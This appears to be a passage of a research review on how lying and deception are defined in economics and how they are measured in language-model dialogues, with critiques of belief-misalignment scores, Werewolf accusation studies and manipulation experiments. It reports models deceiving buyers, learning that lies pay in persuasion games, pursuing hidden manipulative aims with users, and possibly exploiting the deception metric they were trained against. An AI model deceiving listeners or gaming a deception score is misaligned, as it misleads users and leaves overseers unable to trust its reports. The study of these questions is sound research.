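Skyrms and Barrett's account of common-interest contexts supports that shortcut. They think dictionary writers tacitly follow the same rule when they ignore dishonest uses. "Louis Vuitton" doesn't mean a plastic imitation, even though street vendors selling imitations may account for most uses of the name. Researchers could therefore take a sentence's meaning from English as a whole and check it against the facts, if the agents use English normally. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that someone who uses "duck" to mean four isn't lying when he says that two plus two equals duck,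 and that a transcript alone can't show how he uses the word.

The mimicry account applies even to sentences that nobody has used before. Artiga and Paternotte's example is a lie about someone who moved from Bristol to Canberra. The lie copies what an honest speaker would say, even if no honest speaker has ever said it, just as a caterpillar can mimic a snake without resembling any particular species. Applying the definition requires knowing what the listener came to represent and what the statement was for. In humans, a statement's purpose usually depends on the speaker's intention. Checking the sentence against the facts is not a substitute for this knowledge, since the warning about the dangerous road would pass that check.

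## How do lying and deception come apart in economic models?

In some economic models, a statement can be false without misleading anyone, or true and misleading, like the warning about the dangerous road.

### Sobel's definitions

Joel Sobel, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), defines a lie by comparing a statement with what the speaker believes. Each message has an accepted meaning, which is a list of possible states. The message is a lie if the actual state is not on the list, true if it is, and the whole truth if it is the only state listed. Neither the listener's reaction nor the speaker's intention matters, so an ironic remark is usually a lie. Many philosophers would object to this definition, but Sobel cites some evidence for it from ordinary usage. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether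 she meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, and the speaker's belief mattered most.

Deception, for Sobel, depends on how the receiver interprets the message. A message m is deceptive in state s if the sender could have sent another message, n, that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Formally, n must give s some probability, and

q(·|m) = w × q(·|n) + (1 − w) × f,

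where w is less than 1 and f is a distribution that gives s zero probability. The beliefs after m are then a blend of the beliefs after n and something completely wrong.

Sobel's definition compares the receiver's beliefs with what she could have believed, whereas the log-score change compares them with what she believed before. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups, and someone who knows this could lift that cup but lifts the third, which is empty. The receiver's probabilities become (1/2, 1/2, 0), an equal blend of the truth, (1, 0, 0), and a falsehood, (0, 1, 0). Sobel's definition counts this as deception, although her log score improves. He rejects the prior as a baseline partly because a receiver might think the worst whatever the speaker says. Her beliefs would then become less accurate, but it seems wrong to call the message deceptive.

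The definition classifies signals in the mating game as Fallis and Lewis do. An amphibious female's M1 is deceptive in the mixed system, where M2 would have informed the male better, but not in the pooled system. With three or more states, however, a misleading signal can fail to count as deceptive. When only a fifth of predators copy the firefly's flash, a flash makes the male think a predator is less likely. The absence of a flash would make him think both a predator and an empty patch are more likely. Neither set of beliefs is a blend of the other with a falsehood, so the flash does not count as deceptive.

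### A harmless lie and a deceptive truth

Recommendation letters can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose half of all students are good, half are excellent, and outstanding students are too rare to affect the calculation. Professors want employers to judge students correctly, but they all inflate by one step, calling good students "excellent" and excellent students "outstanding".

Every letter is a lie, but employers know the custom, so they can infer from each letter exactly which kind of student they have, and their log score improves by 1 bit. No professor would gain by switching to honest wording, because employers would take a student described as "excellent" to be merely good.

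Now suppose that one excellent student in ten has a professor who wants to keep him as her assistant. She truthfully writes that he is "excellent". Ten good students get this letter for every excellent student who does, so a calibrated employer lowers her probability that he is excellent from 1/2 to 1/11. The employer's log score falls by 2.46 bits. The letter is also deceptive by Sobel's definition, since the employer would have learned the truth from "outstanding".

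In this example, a true statement deceives the receiver because other people lie. Sobel also describes a repeated game in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth early on so that the receiver will trust it later. These early statements are accurate about the state, but they mislead the receiver about the sender.

### When does anyone have to lie?

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. The state is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an act equal to the state, and the sender wants the act to be higher than the state by a fixed amount, b. Messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can verify them. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would exaggerate, so in equilibrium the sender can convey only which interval the state is in. With b = 0.12 and all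 states equally likely, there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63.

The sender in this game can avoid lying by saying "between 0.26 and 1", which is true, though Sobel shows that no equilibrium lets it tell the whole truth every time. But the players could also swap the meanings of the two phrases, which would make every statement a lie without changing anyone's actions, so sharing a language does not guarantee that they will use it honestly.

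Lying is unavoidable in some equilibria if the language is too small. Suppose there are two states, with one word for each, and the sender always says "one" in state 1 but sometimes says "zero" and sometimes "one" in state 0. Saying "one" in state 0 is a lie, and swapping the two words would still leave the sender lying some of the time. If the language had a phrase meaning "either", the sender could use it in place of "one" and convey the same information honestly. Kartik and Sobel derived exaggeration differently, by requiring senders to use higher messages in higher states and repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Only the highest messages are used in the surviving equilibrium, so senders systematically exaggerate, but they fool no one.

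Both sides lose because the sender cannot make honesty credible. With b = 0.12, the sender's average squared loss is 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium, compared with 0.014 if the receiver knew the state. The receiver's loss is 0.035 instead of zero. Sobel proves that in a broad class of these games, the sender does worse on average than under full information. Lying can still help both sides when the language is crude. For example, a speaker who is nearly sure of something but has no words for "nearly sure" may inform her listener better by claiming certainty.

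Sobel calls a message *damaging* if a different message would have led the receiver to a better decision. If the state is 0.28, the truthful message "between 0.26 and 1" leads the receiver to choose 0.63, but the other message would have led to 0.13, which is closer to the state. The message is damaging but not a lie, and it need not be deceptive. The receiver should still listen to the sender, because ignoring the messages would raise the average loss to 0.083.

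*Truthful AI Advisors* ran this game with eight language models as senders. They mostly announced the state plus b instead of naming intervals. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the pattern can subtract b and choose exactly the right act, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

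Most of the messages were bare numbers, so although they look like lies that deceive only the credulous, whether they are lies depends on what the numbers mean. When the state is 0.28, the message "0.40" is false if it means "the state is 0.40", but it is an honest statement of what the sender wants if it means "please choose 0.40". The receiver in the study was an algorithm fitted to the messages, so the results show what a listener could have learned from them, not what any listener believed.

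### Persuading a judge who knows the policy

Under cheap talk, the sender decides what to say after seeing the state. In *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender instead commits in advance to a policy that the receiver knows.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone with no evidence, and would convict 30% after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Each of these groups is 30% of all defendants, so an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants,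 despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

No one has misstated anything, and the judge is calibrated. Her log score improves by 0.28 bits on average, in line with the identity for average accuracy, but it falls by 0.49 bits in the 30% of cases where the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information.

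Commitment matters because a prosecutor who could choose the result afterward would always report guilt, and the judge would ignore the reports. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who runs experiments and may hide the results can sometimes do as well as one who commits. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a punishing response, such as acquittal in the courtroom, that the sender never prefers to the persuasion outcome. Even so, *Truthful AI Advisors* treats cheap talk as the better model of a chatbot, which has already seen the relevant facts and cannot bind itself to a policy that users can check.

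Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, tried to apply the theory to ordinary language. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, played a professor writing to an employer, a prosecutor addressing a judge, and police announcing patrols to drivers. Without retraining the models, the researchers treated a phrase in the prompt about writing style, such as a positive tone, as the sender's strategy. An algorithm repeatedly proposed new phrases for both players, tested them against each other and calculated how often each player should use each one. To imitate commitment, the researchers put the sender's styles and their probabilities into the receiver's prompt.

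When the researchers reduced each message to a recommendation for or against, the senders came close to the theoretical solution, describing strong students as strong and misdescribing some weak ones. Free text gave slightly worse results. In a version with several rounds, the senders began honestly, discovered that lying benefited them, and then lied less after receivers retaliated.

The experiment is better evidence that the search algorithm can find profitable lies than that the receivers understood the policy. An employer who knows that a professor writes positively still doesn't know how often he praises weak students. Removing the commitment text hardly changed how often senders lied. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation may have replaced it, but the text may have given the receivers very little information. The lies also don't reveal the model's own inclinations, since the prompts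 presented false information as an option and the researchers had the sender revise its messages to make them more evasive. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) objects that a policy written into the receiver's prompt doesn't suit open-ended conversation, and in its method the persuader explains the policy during the conversation.

### Separate penalties for lying and deceiving

If lies can be harmless and truths can deceive, an institution has to decide which to penalize. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, put both penalties into one model. One can think of the sender as a job applicant. The state θ is how productive she will be, and s is her private evidence about it. The rules of résumé writing require her to report her credentials, s + x, where x is the amount by which they overstate or understate that evidence. She knows both numbers. She submits a report r, and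 the employer forms an estimate P(r) of her productivity. Her payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ|s))².

The first term is her gain from looking productive. The second penalizes lying, measured as the distance between her report and what the language prescribes. The third penalizes deception, measured as the distance between the employer's estimate and her own expectation. This second distance resembles the KL divergence of the receiver's belief from the sender's, but it compares two averages instead of two whole distributions.

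The employer is calibrated and subtracts the average exaggeration, so exaggeration alone doesn't mislead him. The mismatch between credentials and ability, x, distorts his estimate. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where θ, the error in the applicant's evidence and x each have a variance of 1, and x has a mean of zero. The employer's uncertainty about θ starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0.5, because the applicant is also uncertain about θ.

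| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Share of x left in the report | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty | Applicant's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 89% | 0.35 | 0.633 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 0.43 | 0.524 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.663 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4% | 49 | 0.500 | 12 |

A higher deception penalty makes the applicant correct for x, so the employer learns more. But he then responds more strongly to her report, which makes exaggeration more profitable, so she exaggerates more. A higher lying penalty has the opposite effects because it ties her report more closely to credentials that don't quite match her ability. Without a deception penalty, raising c reduces exaggeration without giving the employer more information.

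The last row approaches a surprising result in the paper. As c shrinks toward zero with e fixed, the report becomes fully revealing even though the exaggeration and the applicant's penalties grow without limit. If c is exactly zero, reports have no fixed scale, and the only equilibrium of this linear form conveys no information. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally. It depends on an employer who expects an exaggeration of 49 and subtracts exactly that. Anyone who took the report at face value would be badly misled, and Sobel discusses a related model in which inflated messages deceive receivers who do so.

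A more practical way to get nearly full revelation is to combine a very high penalty for deception with a moderate penalty for lying. In the example, the best lying penalty is 0.5, which keeps the applicant's expected penalties near 0.5. These expected penalties can approach zero if the institution also adds the right extra penalty for reports that are both untruthful and deceptive. This result supports tolerating predictable exaggeration, but only if the enforcer can tell what the applicant herself believed.

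### An enforcer who sees only the words

In an extension, Bertomeu and Cheynel assume that the enforcer no longer sees s, only the report, r, and what the language prescribed, s + x. It therefore compares the employer's estimate with E(θ|s + x, r), the best estimate of θ from those two numbers.

Two applicants both have credentials of 2. The first has private evidence of 2 and accurate credentials, while the second has evidence of 1 and credentials that overstate her evidence by 1. An enforcer who knew this would give the second applicant a reason to tone down her report. The blind enforcer penalizes any given report equally for both, so they submit the same one. With the variances above, the employer estimates each applicant's productivity at 0.67, while the applicants themselves expect 1 and 0.5. The enforcer's best estimate is also 0.67, so it finds no deception in either case. However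 large the penalty is, the applicants never incur it and it has no effect, so the employer's uncertainty stays at 0.667, as in the first row of the table.

A researcher who has only the transcript of a conversation knows even less than this enforcer, because the transcript does not show what an accurate statement would have been. A researcher who also has the facts can identify false statements, but still cannot tell whether a speaker who passes on a misleading fact does so in good faith or knows that it is misleading.

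The result concerns incentives, so it doesn't rule out all inference from words. If an agent has some other reason not to mislead, its reports will depend differently on s and x, and an observer who knows its strategy can work out s from the report and the prescribed statement. But a penalty based only on that inference gives the agent no such reason. If developers trained an agent against such a score, a score of zero could mean that the agent had stopped deceiving or that the score could not detect the deception. To tell which, they would need evidence of what the agent knew. They could get part of that evidence by controlling what the agent sees, for instance by showing a simulated car dealer the inspection report, but they would need a separate test to find out what the agent concluded from it.

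## Can a listener's change of belief be measured for language agents?

Researchers can more easily find out how a message changed the listener's beliefs than what the speaker had concluded, because they can often choose the listener and ask her what she believes. To calculate a log-score change for the simulated car dealer's customer, they need a defined set of states, such as "sound" and "faulty", the actual state of the car, and the customer's probabilities before and after the dealer speaks.

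Researchers who write a scenario can list the possible states and choose which one is actual. In an ordinary conversation, nobody has listed the states, and the truth may be unknown or disputed.

The customer's probabilities are hard to get even in an experiment. Researchers can calculate them from an assumed rule, ask a language model that plays the customer, or ask real people. An assumed rule fixes in advance how much the customer trusts the dealer. Using a language model works only if its answers are consistent and resemble the beliefs of the listeners who matter. Asking people works only if they can put their beliefs into numbers and the question doesn't change those beliefs.

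### A listener who trusts every statement

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, describe a naive listener for conversations about several yes-or-no features, such as whether a house has a garage. The speaker can describe each feature truthfully, describe it falsely or leave it out. The listener assumes any description is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small.

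Suppose a buyer is 95% trusting and thinks a house is as likely as not to have a garage. The house has no garage, but the seller says it has one. Her probability for the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which changes her log score by log₂(0.05/0.5) = −3.32 bits. If the seller doesn't mention a garage, her probability stays at 0.5 and her log score doesn't change.

| What the seller does | Change from her earlier belief (bits) | Difference from a truthful statement (bits) |
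|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth about the garage | +0.93 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0 | −0.93 |
| Says there is one | −3.32 | −4.25 |

Whether a seller's silence counts as a loss to the buyer depends on the baseline. Her earlier belief is the right baseline for measuring whether she was misled. Comparing her belief with what it would be after a truthful statement, as in Sobel's definition, also counts withheld information. By that measure, a seller who kept quiet about twenty such features would cause a loss of 18.5 bits, more than four times the loss from one lie. Researchers who use the truthful baseline therefore need a list of what the speaker ought to mention.

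Real listeners also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose a buyer thinks a house has an even chance of being damp, and that the seller of a damp house would mention it four times in five. When the seller doesn't mention damp, she lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/6. If the house is damp, the omission has increased the surprisal of the truth for her by 1.58 bits, a change that the naive listener model doesn't include.

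The assumed level of trust also affects the results. A buyer who is 80% trusting loses 1.32 bits from the lie about the garage, while one who is 99% trusting loses 5.64 bits. If the seller lies about one feature and tells the truth about three others, an 80% trusting buyer gains 0.71 bits overall, but a 95% trusting buyer loses 0.54 bits.

Repetition also distorts the measure. If the seller repeats the lie and the model counts each statement as fresh evidence, the loss grows from 3.32 to 7.50 bits, although the buyer has learned nothing new.

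A seller's lie leaves a buyer's log score unchanged if she thinks he is as likely to lie as not, and improves it by 0.93 bits if she expects him to lie 95% of the time. These figures correctly measure the lie's effect on her, but they are a poor way to compare sellers, because a notorious liar would score better than a trusted one who told the same lies.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by how much further from the truth the listener ends up, per message:

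belief misalignment = ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ ) / n.

Here φ lists the actual features as zeros and ones, and b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before the first and after the last of the speaker's n messages. The double bars denote the sum of the differences over all features. A positive score means the listener has become less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer starts with wrong beliefs about two of a house's five features. After three honest messages from the seller, she is right about all five, so the score is (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67.

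The measure differs from the log score in three ways. For the buyer with 95% trust, a lie about one feature adds 0.45 to her distance from the truth and a truthful description of another subtracts 0.45, so a seller who does both scores zero, though by the log score the buyer has lost a net 2.40 bits. The distance also isn't a strictly proper scoring rule, so a speaker who was unsure of a fact could improve its expected score by making the listener certain. Finally, because the measure divides by the number of messages, a lie followed by nine messages about other things scores a tenth as much as the lie alone.

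In the experiments, a language model was used instead of the naive rule to estimate, from the conversation, what the listener believed about each feature. Each estimate was either 0 or 1, which hides changes in confidence. A buyer who went from 55% to 95% sure of a garage would presumably show no change, while one who went from 51% to 49% would show a complete reversal.

Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,000 dialogues between pairs of language models. In these dialogues, a seller tried to get a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asked for a donation, or two agents bargained over books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness. The researchers compared these ratings with belief misalignment and four other measures.

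| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How deceptive a judge model finds each message | 0.58 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages the judge finds false | 0.61 |
| Deception count | Share of messages the judge finds deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deceptive regret | How far beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How far beliefs moved away from the truth | 0.79 |

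Belief misalignment correlated best with the raters' judgments, at 0.79, but with 60 dialogues the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over the next two measures may be due to chance. Because the raters weren't the listeners, the correlation shows that the measure matches what looks deceptive to an observer, but not that it matches what a listener came to believe.

Deceptive regret did surprisingly well, given that it ignores the truth entirely, like Skyrms's quantity of information. In the honest seller example, deceptive regret gives a fairly high score of 2 because the buyer changed her mind six times over three messages.

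### How often did the models deceive?

In the headline result, eight language models, all now old, deceived in about 26% of their messages without being told to. This figure matches the average deception count over the four tasks, so it seems to be based on how the judge model classified each message, not on any change in a listener's belief.

The average belief misalignment of 0.41 does not mean that listeners were usually misled, because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the original scores mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a buyer whose accuracy did not change would score 0.67, and a score of 0.4 would mean that she had become more accurate by 0.4 features per message. The eight models' average scores in that task ranged from 0.20 to 0.67, so under that assumption none of them made buyers less accurate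 on average.

A simple way to check the measure is to tell models to lie or be honest. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. In the bargaining game, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0.16 to 0.47 when told to lie, but also to 0.44 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful, much as people think of what they are trying to suppress. The score seems at least as likely to reflect other things, such as how much the speaker discloses and how well the language model estimates the listener's beliefs.

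They also used the measure as a penalty when training Llama-3.1-8B to play the seller with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained model's misalignment score in new dialogues was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues lowered misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the reward at 0.52.

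The percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. On the linear reading, both sellers made buyers more accurate, the instruction-tuned model by about 0.27 features per message and the trained one by about 0.84. The training may therefore have taught the seller to disclose more per message, which is useful but doesn't mean it stopped deceiving. Because the researchers used the same measure for training and testing, the seller could also have learned to exploit mistakes in how the language model infers beliefs.

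### Asking a language model what it believes

A language model can detect implications that the naive rule would miss. In another of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer wrongly believes the laptop has a touchscreen, a long battery life and a light body. The deception count is zero because the agent never makes a clearly false claim.

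Their example of deception by omission is less convincing. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and does not mention that the charity has yet to help 100 children. The deception count is again zero and the belief misalignment is 0.25, which they attribute to the omission. But according to the recorded beliefs, the donor already thought before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children. The score comes from two other changes after the last message, when the donor supposedly stopped believing in the kitchen and started believing that the charity had high administrative costs. The charity worker would have wanted neither change, and nothing in the conversation explains them, so the score probably reflects an error in the language model's estimates of the donor's beliefs.

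Researchers can instead ask the listening model directly for its probabilities, but the answers may contradict each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models for such contradictions. Suppose a model puts the chance that a news source is careful at 60%, and the chance that a claim is true at 90% if the source is careful and 50% if not. It should then put the overall chance that the claim is true at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the calculated one.

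The two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted however the question was worded, equivalent to about 7 to 9 points near even odds. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap between the answers also varied across wordings, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If a single answer varied that much, a listener at even odds could appear to gain 0.32 bits or lose 0.41 bits without hearing anything. Averaging over several wordings would reduce this noise but not the persistent inconsistencies.

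A model may also fail to update by Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate the rule when they answer without reasoning first. Reasoning models computed exact posteriors when given all the necessary information, and with code they could closely approximate posteriors that have no exact formula. Such a model could stand in for a calibrated receiver, but not for a typical person.

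Filbry and colleagues score a model by the KL divergence of its probabilities from the correct posterior, which is the misreading term in the identity for average log-score change. *BASIL* (2025) uses the same divergence to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and repeats the calculation with different ways of eliciting the probabilities. This is a sensible precaution because a result that depends on the elicitation method may be weak evidence about the message.

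### Accusations in Werewolf

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes of belief in Werewolf, a game where deception is part of the rules. Two of the seven players are secretly wolves, and the rest are villagers who try to identify them. Language models played 200 games and produced 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. The researchers then showed these messages to 40 configurations of open-weight models, each in the position of a villager who had seen the game so far.

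Before each message, the listening model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then received its own ratings and the message, and reported how much its belief had shifted, again from −3 to +3. The true roles are recorded, so researchers can tell whether each shift was toward the truth.

After an outright accusation, the models became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.98 points on average if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf. They also became less suspicious of the accuser. Among accusers the models already trusted, wolves were as persuasive as villagers, raising suspicion of the accused by 0.96 points compared with 0.94. False accusations by trusted wolves raised it by 0.97 points and true ones by 0.89.

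Yang and colleagues describe this as a failure to consider that a trusted accuser might be mistaken or deceptive. They may be right, but equal shifts aren't enough to show it, because even a calibrated listener would respond equally to two accusations she couldn't tell apart. To find out whether the models gave accusations from trusted players too much weight, one would have to compare the size of the shifts with how often such accusations are true.

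In a preliminary test, prior trust made a large difference to how six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to a wolf's accusation. Their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.81 when they trusted the wolf and fell by 0.62 when they distrusted it. Most of the players that wolves accuse are villagers, so a distrusted wolf's lie tended to make these listeners more accurate. The same kind of message can therefore count as misleading or informative depending on whether the listener already trusted the speaker.

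The seven-point scale can show the direction of a shift, but it doesn't give probabilities, so nobody can convert a one-point shift into bits. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that showing a model its earlier rating may anchor its answer. Without seeing that rating, though, the model might have reassessed the whole game instead of just the accusation.

### Beliefs that move without a deceiver

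A language model's stated beliefs can change when nobody is trying to change them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for ten rounds. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions just from reading long texts by political and historical figures. Models that did their own web research changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers.

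The changes did not seem to depend on the relevant passages. In three conservative works selected for this test, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer 83% to 90% of the time, about as often as with the full text. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than specific information in it.

These results are not evidence of deception, because most of the questions have no agreed answer and so there is no actual state for a model's belief to move away from. But they suggest that a change of belief during a long conversation may not be due to what the speaker said about the topic. A better baseline would be the same listener's belief after an equally long conversation with an honest speaker, or after reading unrelated text.

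The amount of change also depended on whether the researchers measured stated beliefs or behavior. They measured stated beliefs by asking a model whether it supported a position, and behavior by having it choose between actions that implied a position. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 13.0% of its stated beliefs but 25.6% of its choices. For Grok 4, stated beliefs changed slightly more than choices. Ranking these two models by changes in stated beliefs would therefore give a very different result from ranking them by changes in behavior.

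### Does a model listen the way it speaks?

If the same language model plays both seller and buyer, we might expect the buyer to understand how the seller talks. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Assertion and Belief*, using Moore's paradox, the observation that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but sounds absurd when someone asserts it.

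The researchers gave 12 models a dozen situations that a speaker might be in. In one, the speaker has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't stop believing that it isn't. Each model rated how likely she would be to say each of four sentences in that situation: that the skywalk is safe, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or that it is safe but she doesn't believe it. In separate prompts, the model saw one of the sentences and rated how likely the speaker was to be in each situation.

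By Bayes' rule, a listener should infer only situations in which the speaker would say the sentence. Most models didn't do this. As speakers on the skywalk, they generally would say that it wasn't safe rather than use the paradoxical sentence, but as listeners, many of them inferred the skywalk situation from that sentence.

Without reasoning, the models accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out when acting as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. Only Qwen 4B, K2 7B and K2 36B-A4B matched their own speech in every situation without reasoning, and only K2 36B-A4B did with it. Judging by their reasoning, the models tended to recall and apply a rule about the paradox without working out what the speaker would say.

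A simulated listener can therefore misread even an honest speaker when both are the same model. The sentences in this test are very unusual, so the mismatch may be much smaller for a plain statement such as "the house has a garage". Researchers can check this by having the model rate what it would say as the seller in each state. They can then calculate the posterior from those ratings and compare it with the beliefs the model reports as the buyer.

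### Asking people

The obvious way to measure effects on human users is to ask them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings changed by about 16 points on average, regardless of direction.

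Methods that look for manipulation in the text predicted these changes poorly. Only one of nine scores from earlier work, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, at 0.14. This supports measuring listeners directly, since a conversation can contain a lot of manipulative language without changing anyone's mind.

Language models that read the conversation and the person's first rating did better at predicting the second, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Adding people's demographics and personality scores did not consistently help. Newer models may predict better than the four tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Still,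 these results are a reason to check a language model's beliefs against a person's before using them as a substitute.

Many of the statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", are too vague to be clearly true or false. Shen and colleagues can therefore measure how much people's ratings changed, but not whether their beliefs became less accurate. A rating of 70 may also express moderate agreement rather than a 70% probability.

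*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) avoids some of this vagueness by asking people about a particular conspiracy theory they are unsure about. Participants rated their belief before and after a language model argued for the theory. The researchers then told them that the model might have used false information, and had another copy of the model rebut its false claims before participants rated their belief a third time. An experiment that may mislead people needs such a correction, and the third rating measures how well it worked.

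The comparison also matters when the listeners are people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports how often participants changed their minds relative to a group that used flip cards instead of talking to an AI. The difference measures the AI's effect beyond that of the flip cards. But if the flip cards were misleading, an AI that misled people equally often would appear to have no effect.

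### Which beliefs to ask about

All these methods measure only the beliefs that researchers think to ask about. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. A buyer who infers that it also has many bedrooms may visit a house too small for her. If the statement raises the probability she assigns to many bathrooms from 0.5 to 0.95, and to many bedrooms from 0.5 to 0.8, she gains 0.93 bits of information about the bathrooms and loses 1.32 bits about the bedrooms. Researchers who asked only about bathrooms would conclude that the seller had informed her.

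A false statement can also make the buyer's beliefs more accurate. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who falsely calls it big may give the buyer a better idea of the number of bedrooms, which could be what she cares about most. Abdulhai and colleagues left such connections between features out of their tasks because human raters would have found them hard to judge. Adding up the bits for each feature is also wrong when features are connected. The log score for the whole house then requires the buyer's probability for each combination of features, and five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations.

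Asking more questions could interfere with the conversation. A buyer who has just given her probability that the house is damp is more likely to notice when the seller avoids the subject. With a language model, researchers can prevent this by putting each question to a separate copy and discarding the copy afterward. With people, they can ask one group before the conversation and another group after it, which gives the average change but not the change in any one person.

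## Can a language agent's own belief and motive be measured?

Suppose two car dealers each tell a buyer that a faulty car is sound. One has an accurate inspection report, but the other's report wrongly passed the car. The buyer's log score falls by the same amount in both cases, but the second dealer has only repeated a mistake. To tell the dealers apart, researchers need to know what each believed and whether each spoke in order to give the buyer a false belief.

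Under functional definitions, whether a signal is deceptive depends on what has kept it in use rather than on the agent's motive. When an agent writes a new sentence in a new situation, there may be little history to examine. The main formal alternative keeps intention in the definition and tests for it through the agent's choices.

### A test for intention

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. Ward and colleagues formalize this with structural causal games, which model how several agents' decisions cause outcomes and payoffs. The dealer with the wrong report is not deceiving, because it believes what it says. A dealer that never looked at its report could be, because it doesn't believe the car is sound. Under the traditional definition, this second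 dealer would not be deceiving, because it doesn't believe the car is faulty either.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines "intentionally" by saying that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, he intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since being sure that it would be destroyed anyway would not change his mind.

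The table applies the test to three dealers who know that a car is faulty. The buyer will buy it only if she believes it is sound.

| Dealer's pay | Says "sound" | Says "faulty" | Says "faulty" to a buyer who will think it sound anyway | Intends the false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for a sale | 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 100 for reading out a script | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 100 for a sale and 5 for the script | 105 | 0 | 100 | Yes, as one of two reasons |

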